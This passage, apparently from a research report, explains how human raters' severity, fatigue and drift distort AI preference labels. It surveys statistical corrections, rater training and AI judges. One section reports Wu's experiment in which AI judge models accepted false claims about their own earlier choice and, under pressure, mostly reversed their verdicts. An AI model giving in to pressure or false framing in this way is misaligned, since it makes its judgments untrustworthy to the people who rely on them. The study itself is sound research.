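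A second rater doesn't necessarily help. If Ben scores the same batches in the same order and his average also falls by a point, the second batch may be worse, or both raters may have become harsher after lunch. Suppose Ben instead scores the batches in the opposite order and averages 5.5 both times. His severity must then have increased by as much as the answers improved, so x = b, where b is the increase in his severity. If he and Ana became harsher by the same amount, x, a and b are all 0.5. But if Ana didn't change, the first batch is a full point better and Ben became a full point harsher.

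Having a rater score the same answers twice shows how much her scoring has changed. If Ana rescores twenty of the morning's answers in the afternoon and gives them half a point less, then a, the drop in her scores, is 0.5. Gold items, which have agreed scores, would show the same change and also how far her morning scores were from those.

Shuffling all the answers separately for each rater also works, provided the raters judge the same answers. Suppose Ben scores half a point below Ana on answers they both judged in the morning, and a full point below her on answers she judged in the morning and he judged in the afternoon. Ben then became half a point harsher in the afternoon, regardless of how good the answers were.

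Developers should choose at random which answers a rater scores again. An answer that got a top score the first time probably benefited from some luck, so its second score will tend to be lower even if the rater hasn't changed. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that two common checks on rescored test answers, the rate of exact agreement and the t-statistic, can be seriously misleading. Reweighting the sample corrects their expected values but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests work.

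### Taking severity out of a score

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, is one of the most widely used ways to adjust scores for severity. In its simplest form,

ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = q − s − τ_k

Here q is the quality of the answer, s is the rater's severity, and the threshold τ_k describes how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds a term for task difficulty.

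Suppose a three-point scale has thresholds of −1 for a score of 2 and 1 for a score of 3, and an answer has a quality of 1. A rater with a severity of 0 gives it the top score 47% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 does so 21% of the time. Their average scores are 2.4 and 2.0.

To fit the model, a computer searches for the qualities, severities and thresholds that make the recorded scores most probable. A rater who scores lower than colleagues on shared answers gets a higher s, which raises the estimated quality of all the answers that rater judged. Raters don't all need to share answers with each other. If Ana shares some with Ben, and Ben shares others with Chloe, the model can compare Ana's severity with Chloe's. If the raters form two groups with no answers in common, it can't compare severity between the groups.

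*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the model to human ratings of AI summaries from OpenAI to correct the summaries' quality estimates for rater severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also uses it for summaries, and adds a term for how hard it is to get a high score on each dimension of quality.

Some raters, such as one who scores good answers low and bad ones high, don't fit the model whatever severity it assigns them. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to hate-speech ratings. It treats a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept the ratings are meant to measure, and advises against adjusting the model until the data fit.

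### Severity that drifts

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole job. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets it change from day to day:

severity today ~ Normal(severity yesterday, v)

The best guess for a rater's severity today is their severity yesterday, and v describes how much that particular rater's severity typically changes overnight. The model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior expectation, here that most raters hardly drift. This expectation has little influence when there is plenty of data, but when there are few scores per day, it keeps the model from treating every random fluctuation as a change in the rater.

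Uto tested the model on essays by 134 Japanese university students. Ten ordinary raters scored all the essays on a five-point scale over four days, a quarter each day, in a different random order for each rater. Five more raters also scored them, three with instructions to change their severity from day to day and two with instructions to favour certain scores, such as 1, 3 and 5. The table shows the estimated severities of the three raters told to drift and three of the ordinary ones. One unit is about one standard deviation of essay quality.

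| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Become harsher | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 13 | Go up and down | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 6 | None | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 9 | None | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |

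The estimates follow the instructions closely. Uto's formula multiplies these units by 1.7, so Rater 11's change over the four days divided the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 13. Rater 4 drifted about as much as Rater 12, despite having no instructions to do so. Most of the ordinary raters were steady, though, and the lasting differences between them were larger than their changes over time. Rater 3 stayed close to −1 throughout, while Rater 8 stayed between 0.17 and 0.37. For a group like this, a correction with one fixed severity per rater would probably remove most of the error caused by differences in severity.

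The test showed that the model can find drift that people produce on purpose, but not that its corrected scores are more accurate, because nobody knew the true quality of the essays. Each essay also had fifteen scores. In simulations with only two scores per essay, the typical error in the severity estimates fell from 0.40 to 0.28 when the model assumed that severity changes gradually, but the typical error in the estimates of essay quality fell only from 0.57 to 0.55. All the models in these comparisons let severity vary by day, so the comparisons don't measure how much a developer gains by modelling drift rather than ignoring it.

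### Sensitivity that changes

A rater's sensitivity, like their severity, may change during a session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a model that multiplies the right-hand side of the Rasch formula by a sensitivity that can rise and fall over the session. The model also lets the quality of the previous item affect the rater's severity on the current one.

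They fitted the model to ratings by 100 people, who each smelled ten odours at home and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they seemed. Every set included the same two odours, which linked people who had otherwise smelled different things. Average sensitivity rose from about 0.86 at the first odour to 1.10 at the eighth or ninth, then dipped to 1.05. People apparently got better with practice, but ten odours are too few to show much about fatigue. The previous odour seemed to strongly influence some people, but the 95% intervals for those estimates included zero.

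The terms for order improved the model's WAIC, a measure of how well it should predict new ratings, by only 14 points. Terms for people's individual reactions to particular odours, and for odours that scored unusually high or low on one scale, had together improved it by about 1,500. If the same holds for AI answers, a developer who models the order of the items but ignores personal taste will miss most of what makes raters differ.

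### What changes with pairs

Comparisons need a different correction, because a rater's severity cancels within a pair, even if it drifts. A model of pairwise labels can therefore leave out s and the thresholds. It still has to include each rater's sensitivity k, lapse rate ℓ and pull b towards a position or feature, which don't cancel, and let them change over time. This amounts to fitting a separate psychometric function to each rater for each part of the shift.

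This takes a lot of data, because one choice between two answers carries little information. If a rater's k falls from 2 to 1 during a shift, their accuracy on gold pairs whose answers differ by one unit falls from 88% to 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a developer needs about 105 gold pairs from each end of the shift. If the rater sees five in the first hour and five in the last, that takes 21 shifts. Detecting a 14% fall in k, roughly what the radiologists might have experienced over a day in the clinic, would require about 1,700 gold pairs from each end. A developer can collect that many by pooling raters, but would then learn only the average change, not which raters got worse.

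### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers. Their model assumes that each item has one true answer. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each true answer. The model also assumes that raters err independently. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) writes this assumption out for two raters:

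P(both labels | true answer) = P(label 1 | true answer) × P(label 2 | true answer)

The computer starts with a guess at the true answers, perhaps the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's confusion matrix. It then uses the matrices to calculate the probability of each answer for every item, and repeats the two steps until the values stop changing.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three raters compare the same pairs, and each is equally accurate whether A or B is better. The first agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and those two agree with each other on 52%. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂,

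2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The three agreement rates give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and solving the equations gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for the three raters. If the first rater picks A and the others pick B, a majority vote picks B. But the model gives A a probability of 80%, because it gives the first rater's choice more weight than the other two combined.

The equations have a second solution, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and every true answer reversed. *BayesPath* (2026), which applies the model to AI readings of pathology slides, notes that votes alone can't rule out this kind of relabelling. It uses a separate initial belief about each slide to choose between the solutions. The GitHub study used 400 gold labels from people. It also had only two raters, both AI models, and one agreement rate isn't enough to determine two accuracies.

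It matters even more that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose the two poor raters make the same mistakes because both pick the longer answer when they get tired. They agree with each other on every pair, and still agree with the good rater on 58%. The same equations then give the poor raters an accuracy of 1.0 and the good one 0.58. Raters who share a schedule or a run of upsetting prompts could produce a milder version of this error.

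The assumption of one true answer suits questions of fact better than questions of taste. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that the model's estimates diverged from the raw spread of opinion in two sets of safety ratings. The paper doesn't claim that the raw spread is correct, but a developer who wants to know how many people find an answer unsafe shouldn't use a model that counts minority ratings as errors.

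Some items are also harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a variant called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on the rater's ability multiplied by how easy the item is. For pairs, this is much like multiplying k by the difference in quality.

### Trusting suspicious labels less

Some methods built for preference learning don't need several raters per pair. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses an AI judge to estimate the probability p that a rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as thinking a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. The method then sets the assumed sensitivity for that label:

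k = σ(c × (t − p))

The threshold t sets where distrust begins, and c sets how sharply it grows. With c at 10 and t at 0.5, a label with a p of 0.2 gets a k of 0.95, and a label with a p of 0.9 gets a k of 0.02. While the reward model still scores both responses equally, one label with a p of 0.2 affects it more than forty labels with a p of 0.9.

The main test used a dataset of about 29,000 cases designed to provoke 29 known biases. The researchers turned each case into a pair with a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with k fixed at 1, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted k. When half of the simulated labels were biased, the model was correct 47.9% of the time with the fixed k and 82.7% with the adjusted k.

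The baseline was bound to do badly, because if most labels favour the wrong answer, using a single k for all of them rescales the scores but leaves that answer ahead. Other fixed values did no better. The gain came from the judge's ability to spot the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used cases with known answers to choose c and t, and to reverse the judge's verdicts on biases that it tended to get backwards.

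An AI judge can recognise a fallacy in an answer, but it can't detect from the text whether the rater was tired. A developer could instead lower k for labels given late in a shift or after distressing work. In the earlier example, 20% of labels came from raters in an altered state, which moved the overall preference by three percentage points. Giving those labels half the weight would reduce the shift to 1.7 points. The developer would first need evidence that the state changes judgments, because otherwise the correction would underweight good labels.

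The paper also acknowledges a risk of paternalism when an AI system reinterprets what people explicitly chose.

### Reading strength from speed

People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use this to learn how far apart two answers are from a single label. Their method sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this ranking, so that faster choices get larger gaps and every chosen answer scores above the rejected one. The chance that a comparison comes next in the ranking is

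exp(its gap) / sum of exp(gap) over all comparisons not yet ranked

When a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. The method ranks comparisons only within a group, so it doesn't matter if one rater is twice as fast as another.

With simulated choices and response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared AI answers, with four labels per pair. These performed poorly, even when the researchers accounted for text length. They suggest that the times were uninformative because workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge several qualities and write justifications.

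Agreement among the four workers was a better guide to the strength of a preference. Ranking pairs by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. It also matched Bradley–Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs, although measuring agreement requires several labels per pair. The workers' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

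Tiredness could distort response times in either direction. Suppose a rested rater takes 20 seconds over a clear pair and 40 over a close one. If tiredness makes the rater rush, and a close pair takes 15 seconds, the method will treat that preference as stronger than the one for the clear pair. If tiredness slows the rater down, later preferences will look weaker than they are. Lapses would be worse, since a rater who clicks without reading produces the fastest labels, and the method would assign those pairs the largest gaps in preference.

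Ranking each comparison only against others that the same rater made in the same hour would remove the effect of a gradual change in the rater's pace. Kaufmann and colleagues' method allows such groups, and they mention labelling sessions as one possibility. This grouping wouldn't remove careless clicks, which a developer would have to catch with a minimum reading time or very easy pairs whose correct answer is known.

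### Losses that expect errors

Another approach is to assume that errors have reversed some fraction ε of the labels and correct the training loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary loss for the label as recorded, and L′ is the loss for the opposite label. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model scores the better answer 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is correct and 1.31 if it is reversed. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. When 80% of labels are correct and 20% are reversed, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with no label errors.

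The correction makes training less stable because it increases the difference between the two losses from 1 to 1.67, which gives each label a larger effect on training. When ε is 0.5, the formula divides by zero, and the labels contain no information. According to the guide, ε is between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real data. The Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for raters' inconsistency over close pairs, so ε should count only the errors beyond that.

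A developer who doesn't know ε can use a symmetric loss, for which L and L′ add up to a constant. Random reversals then shrink the differences between good and bad reward models but don't change which one is best, as long as ε is below one half. Position bias might cause more errors when the better answer is on the right than when it is on the left. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that unequal error rates of this kind reduce to the equal case, essentially because the order of the answers is arbitrary.

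Raters probably don't make mistakes equally often on every pair, though. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the chance of a reversal depend on the prompt and the answers.

Luo and colleagues estimate a reliability weight for every comparison while training the model. When they reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, the weighted version's win rate didn't fall as errors increased. The weighted version even did better than ordinary DPO trained on unaltered labels, perhaps because those already contained mistakes. It matched the strongest recent method, and its corrections were concentrated on the labels that had been reversed.

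They also prove that, with one label per pair, every reversed label can be identified only if the gaps between answers grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Close pairs don't have gaps that large.

### Sending work to the freshest rater

A developer could try to give each item to someone in a fit state to judge it, instead of correcting labels afterwards. In his master's dissertation, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tested a system that does this, but he used simulated annotators, so the experiment did not involve any real person's mood or fatigue.

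Each of three groups had 30 simulated annotators, whose average accuracy was typically about 75%. Mood varied on a scale from 1 to 10, and each point above an annotator's own average raised accuracy by 6%. Fatigue began after 50 labels and got worse with every 20 more. Each step lowered performance by 2% in one version and 4% in another. Mortágua adapted the mood effect from research on productivity but found no measurements of the fatigue effect and had to assume it.

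For each item, the system predicted every annotator's current accuracy from past accuracy, mood and recent workload, and picked the best. The tasks were five standard classification problems, including handwritten digits, wine quality and survival on the Titanic. The system obtained 37% more correct labels than one that used only past accuracy when the fatigue effect was weaker, and 42% more when it was stronger. The classifiers trained on its labels were only 2.5% and 3.7% more accurate.

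The system had access to the rules that determined how the simulated annotators tired, which no developer knows for real ones. The comparison also favoured it because a system that selects annotators only by past accuracy will keep choosing the same few people, and an annotator who did all the work for two periods of the simulated day would lose 36% to fatigue even in the milder version. A simple rota might therefore have achieved much of the gain without measuring anyone's mood, but the dissertation didn't test one.

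### A bias that everyone shares

Suppose every rater, at all times, gives an answer 0.4 extra units of quality for each unit of warmth. If w is an answer's warmth, they pick A with probability

σ(k × [(q_A − q_B) + 0.4 × (w_A − w_B)])

Warmth may really be worth 0.4 units, or it may be worth nothing and every rater may be biased towards it by that amount. Any set of labels is equally probable under both explanations, so no amount of data can show which is correct.

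None of the statistical methods can detect an error that all raters share. If all raters are equally severe, the Rasch model can't distinguish harsh raters from poor answers, so researchers have to fix the zero point by convention. The Dawid–Skene model treats shared errors as accuracy, and ResponseRank would treat a quick, unanimous choice of the warmer answer as a strong preference. A loss function that lets the error rate depend on the answers could correct for a preference for warmth, but only if someone had already decided that this preference was an error.

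A bias that comes and goes is easier to find than a constant one. If raters overvalue warmth only after hours of distressing work, their choices can be compared with the ones they make on the same pairs when rested. A constant bias has to be checked against something other than the raters' own choices. For example, a pharmacist can check the dose in a medical answer, and users can report a month later whether the advice helped. Gold items, which are scored against an answer key written by experts, work only if the experts don't have the same bias. If they also overvalue warmth, the raters who share their bias will appear to be the best calibrated.

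## Can training and task design make raters more accurate?

Developers can adjust labels statistically after raters have given them, but they can also try to get better labels from the start by training raters, checking their work, changing their hours or asking them a different question. Most research on these remedies comes from other kinds of rating, such as job appraisals, language tests and medical exams.

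### Training on explained examples

Frame-of-reference training gives raters a shared idea of what good and bad work look like. In a typical session for people who will assess managers, the trainer goes through each quality on the form, such as decisiveness, and describes behaviour that deserves a high or a low score. The trainees watch a practice video, score it and compare their scores. The trainer then gives the experts' scores and explains them. A session can take as little as 45 minutes.

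This training targets lasting differences in how raters understand the task. It doesn't reduce fatigue, although a clear standard might take less effort to apply at the end of a shift.

*Rater training revisited*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues, found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate on average. It included over four times as many studies as its 1994 predecessor. The gains depended on how researchers measured accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the correct ones. If three performances deserve 2, 3 and 4, a harsh rater who gives them 1, 2 and 3 still has a perfect correlation of 1, while a rater who gives them 3, 2 and 4 has the right average but a correlation of only 0.5.

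That is encouraging for preference labels, because this measure is affected only when a rater puts answers in the wrong order. Those errors remain when a rater compares two answers, while harshness cancels out.

Practice may matter more than instruction in training raters. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately against a more rigorous control group than earlier studies had used. Making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Instruction in what good performance looks like made raters agree more with one another but no more accurate than the control group.

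In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis followed 20 experienced English teachers as they scored recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test. They scored 100 answers before training and 100 in each of three sessions afterwards, over about three weeks. Before training, they had no scoring guide, only examples with official scores. The training added the guide, explanations of the example scores, and practice with the official score shown after each attempt.

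After training, the teachers agreed more with each other and with the official scores. Further experience changed little, though their agreement with the official scores kept rising somewhat. All 20 teachers received the training, so some of the improvement could have come from practice alone. In the first session, before any training, they were already about as consistent as working raters, which suggests that a good set of examples may account for much of raters' consistency. The more accurate and consistent teachers went back to the examples more often and took longer to decide.

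Training may also reduce errors that come from a rater's background. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained people rated 112 samples of non-native speech. A brief online course reduced the influence of their backgrounds and attitudes, at least in the short run.

### Mixed results from medical exams

Medical schools train the examiners who watch students treat a real or simulated patient. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of this training and found inconsistent effects. In one, 21 doctors scored videos of 242 students, some of them after a 90-minute workshop. The workshop had no measurable effect on their accuracy but made them stricter. Several other studies also found that trained examiners gave lower marks.

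The largest trial in the review randomly assigned 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. Half spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance, learning the agreed scores and discussing them. The training didn't improve their overall accuracy. They scored a borderline performance more accurately, and the most extreme examiners moved closer to the rest, but these were secondary outcomes, which give weaker evidence.

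If the borderline result holds up, training could improve preference labels on close pairs, where errors do the most damage to reward models. Raters make most of their errors on these pairs, and Wu's reward models lost almost all their signal when the reversed labels were on the closest ones. The extra strictness would do little harm, since it cancels within a pair.

It's unclear how long the benefits last. *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (Gorman and Rentsch, 2016) found that ratings were still better two weeks after a session. In Thampy and colleagues' review, a study of 36 physical therapists found better accuracy a month after training, except among those who had been accurate to begin with. A study that tested examiners only after two months found no improvement in agreement, but it couldn't show whether the benefits had faded or the training had never worked. None of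 the review's 20 studies tested refresher courses, although many institutions require them.

Developers may be able to use newly trained raters in place of experienced ones if they test the new raters for accuracy first. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016), 14 new raters who had passed an accuracy test produced essay scores about as reliable and valid as those of 16 experienced raters. The test had removed the weaker recruits, so the comparison doesn't show that training alone can bring everyone to that level.

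### Raters who agree with each other but not with experts

A Google study, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), shows how trained raters can agree without being right. Nine full-time raters in Hyderabad judged whether an AI model's text made sense by itself, and then whether a source document supported everything in it.

The raters' training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which they wrote a reason for every rating. The researchers looked for common mistakes, told the raters about them and rewrote the instructions. They then checked more ratings and settled the hard cases that the raters had collected. Two of the researchers rated 50 examples from each of two tasks, discussed them and agreed on the answers. The table shows how often individual raters agreed with one another and with these experts.

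| Question | Agreement between raters | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the summary understandable by itself? | 80% | 60% |
| Does the article support the summary? | 89% | 86% |
| Is the chatbot's reply understandable? | 96% | 81% |
| Does the document support the reply? | 89% | 78% |

On every question, raters agreed with each other more than with the experts. On whether summaries were understandable, they matched the experts no better than chance would predict, given how common each answer was. The raters tended to be lenient where the experts were critical, so many of their differences were in the same direction. The experts weren't necessarily right, since most disagreements involved vague text. The experts also had more time and could talk to each other.

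The raters' own quality checks did not reveal the gap. A project lead from their team reviewed about 4% of the judgments on chatbot replies and rated 99% of those as good. A checker who has learned the same standard as the raters will approve the mistakes that standard produces.

Clearer instructions can also raise agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) sorted political texts into categories. They often disagreed on one task, deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They added definitions, rules for what to include and guidance on mixed cases, then sorted the same 100 texts again. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other raters may improve less, because the three coders were the study's own researchers and had seen the texts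 before. But a difference this large suggests that developers should check for vague instructions before attributing disagreement to tired raters.

### Checking raters during the work

Gold items can catch a rater who stops paying attention, which training can't do, but only if the items are easy enough. In the earlier example with four raters, a careful one was right on 99% of very easy pairs, and one who answered 30% of pairs without reading was right on 85%. If a developer hid 20 such pairs in the work and flagged anyone who got two or more wrong, the check would catch 82% of the inattentive raters and wrongly flag fewer than 2% of the careful ones.

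The same check would flag only 11% of raters who read everything but have half the normal sensitivity, because they rarely miss an easy pair. Finding them requires harder gold items, but experts may not agree on the answers to those. Brief lapses are also hard to catch. If every tenth pair is gold, a rater who guesses for 20 pairs will see only two gold items and will get both right a quarter of the time.

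Gold items can train raters as well as test them if the software shows and explains the correct answer. McCusker and Hauenstein's results support this, since feedback made practice more effective. The threat of losing work seems to help less, since Hata and colleagues' stricter requirement drove many crowd workers away without making workers more accurate. No study has measured how much gold-item feedback improves preference labels. On questions of taste, this feedback also risks teaching raters to guess what the person who wrote the answer key likes.

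Hidden repeats suit such questions better because they need no answer key. Each repeat also gives the developer another usable label. Repeating an item on a different day addresses random error and drift, but not lasting bias.

A developer can also recalibrate raters by showing them the same scored examples at the start of every batch. Davis's teachers reviewed examples before each session, and after training they also reviewed the scoring guide. They kept their accuracy for the three weeks, but no comparison group skipped the review, so the review may not be why.

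The strongest argument for recalibrating raters is that their reference point moves, as described earlier. If raters judge a better model in June than in March, fixed examples give them the same points of comparison in both months. The examples should span the whole range of quality, because seeing only excellent answers would make ordinary ones look worse. The benefit is probably smaller for pairwise labels, because a higher standard applies to both answers and cancels out unless it also changes what raters care about.

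### Hours, breaks and distressing work

Shorter sessions are meant to reduce the loss of sensitivity and the lapses that may come with tiredness. The best evidence for them is the TOEFL shift study, in which the most accurate raters worked shifts of three two-hour sessions. The evidence for breaks themselves is weaker. In a study by Andersson and colleagues, nurses gave similar urgency ratings before and after a break, though nobody knew which ratings were correct. Neither study had raters compare AI answers.

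Whether breaks are worth their cost depends on how much tiredness reduces k. For close pairs, the number of labels needed to find the better answer is proportional to 1/k². If k fell by 14%, as it might have for radiologists after a day in the clinic, a label from a tired rater would be worth about 0.74 of one from a rested rater. If breaks prevented the whole loss, a developer who pays by the hour would benefit from them as long as they took up less than about a quarter of the affected hours. Breaks would be worth more if tiredness also makes raters favour longer answers, because extra labels don't remove a bias.

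Developers can mix the tasks at almost no cost. If raters judge both legal and coding questions throughout the day, instead of leaving one kind to the end, tiredness will shrink all the gaps between the reward model's scores by the same proportion, and the developer can compensate by adjusting the penalty on policy optimisation.

Violent and abusive content can harm the people who label it, which is reason enough to limit their exposure. Limits might also improve preference labels if distressed raters reward comforting answers, but nobody has tested that hypothesis. As a precaution, a developer could keep people who have just done safety labelling away from comparisons about grief or loneliness. Spreading distressing prompts over more people would reduce each person's exposure but expose more people, and it isn't known whether this would shift fewer labels than giving the prompts to a smaller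 group.

### Pairs, scales, best–worst choices and ties

Pairwise choices have the advantage of removing the effect of a rater's severity. Davis tested a related format with the English teachers, who heard two recorded answers and decided whether both deserved the same score. Davis expected this to be easier than scoring the answers separately, but the teachers were worse at telling them apart. Many found it hard to remember the first recording while judging the second.

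A rater who compares two short texts can look back at the first, so the problem may not arise with most chatbot answers. It could arise with research reports that are too long to remember in full. The teachers also had to decide whether two answers deserved the same score, which is different from choosing the better one.

With best–worst choices, a rater sees several answers, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, and the rater reads four answers instead of the ten needed to judge five pairs separately.

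Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people judge how positive or negative words and phrases are. With the same total number of judgments, best–worst choices gave more reliable results than ordinary rating scales. But words and phrases take seconds to read, whereas four long answers would strain a rater's memory more than two. One error can also affect several of the five comparisons that come from each best–worst choice. If the rater overlooks a mistake in answer A, three of them may be wrong.

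If raters can declare a tie, they don't have to choose at random between answers they find equally good. When the reward model scores two answers equally, a forced choice pushes the scores apart in a random direction, whereas a tie leaves them unchanged. Ties may also make preferences look less stable than they are, as they probably did in the three-day retest.

But allowing ties lets a tired rater avoid hard choices. Suppose a rater with a k of 1 calls a tie unless one answer seems at least half a unit better. When A is truly one unit better, the rater picks A 62% of the time, picks B 18% of the time and calls a tie on the rest. Later in the day, the rater calls a tie unless the difference seems to be at least one and a half units, and so picks A 38% of the time, picks B 8% of the time and calls a tie on more than half of such pairs. A developer who discards the ties and fits a Bradley–Terry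 model would get a gap of 1.2 from the early labels and 1.6 from the late ones, although neither the answers nor the rater's sensitivity has changed. Keeping the ties and estimating each rater's threshold would avoid this error.

### Judges that don't get tired

An AI judge's performance doesn't vary with the time of day, and if each comparison starts in a new conversation, earlier items can't influence it. This eliminates errors caused by changes in a rater's state, but the judge can still be inaccurate.

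Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small AI judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 300 answers to questions about facts, mathematics, writing and other subjects. Each judge scored every answer three times from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But Llama's scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average scores from nine people, and Qwen's at only 0.340. Llama's scores also averaged 23 points higher than the people's, and Qwen's almost 10 points higher.

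Exact repetition is weak evidence that a language model scores answers well. Developers can adjust how much randomness the model uses, and with none it would normally give the same score each time, whether or not that score was right. Both models date from 2024, so their poor match with people may not apply to stronger judges. The answers also came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is far more agreement than raters usually reach on good chatbot answers.

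Newer models do much better at a different task. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 AI models sort texts from 14 political science studies and compared them with the three researchers, who used the same instructions. In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha was only 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

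The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. In the more reliable tasks, the average model matched one researcher 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, but only 66% when they disagreed. Replacing people with models therefore wouldn't remove disagreement that comes from vague texts or instructions. Sorting texts by written rules also differs from choosing the better answer, so these results support AI judges more for rubric scoring than for questions of taste.

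### Telling fifteen judges that they chose the other answer

People in Wu's experiment rarely objected when the software presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI models from eight developers. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. The next message told the model, in a calm tone, that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger.

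Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. Models were more likely to accept it when their first preference had been weak. The models' first choices and reasons were still in the conversation, while the people had to rely on memory, so these figures don't show that AI judges have better self-knowledge than people.

To see how much the models depended on their written reasons, Wu repeated the test with only "A" or "B" as the first reply. One model, DeepSeek-R1, then accepted the false statement in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six rejected nearly all the false statements in both versions. Wu's abstract overstates this result by describing a general surge from near zero to over 50%.

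Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but explicitly pressed the model to change it. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

In ordinary AI feedback, a judge usually sees a pair of answers once and gives its verdict without this kind of conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those verdicts are wrong. It does show that a developer shouldn't tell an AI judge which answer somebody else prefers. The answers themselves could also put pressure on the judge, for example if a model learned to write that any careful reader would agree with it, but Wu didn't test that.

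A bias in an AI judge may also do more damage than the same bias in one rater. If one judge that overvalues warmth labels all 100,000 pairs, every label has the same bias, whereas a thousand people would differ in how much they overvalue it. Using several models would help only if their biases differed, and they may not, since many models have learned from similar human preferences.

### Using AI judges to watch the people

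A consistent but imperfect judge is well suited to detecting drift in raters, just as a kitchen scale that reads 30 grams too high can still show that a bag of flour has lost weight. A developer could have one fixed AI judge label every pair that people label, then compare how often the judge and the raters agree at the start and end of a shift.

Suppose the judge matches people's stable preferences 75% of the time, its errors are independent of the raters' errors, and tiredness lowers the raters' own match from 80% to 75%. Agreement between judge and raters would then drop from 65% to 62.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, a developer would need about 5,800 comparisons from each end of the shift. The project is already collecting these labels, so the only extra cost is running the judge. The pairs have to be in random order, because otherwise the effect of harder pairs late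 in the day could be mistaken for tiredness.

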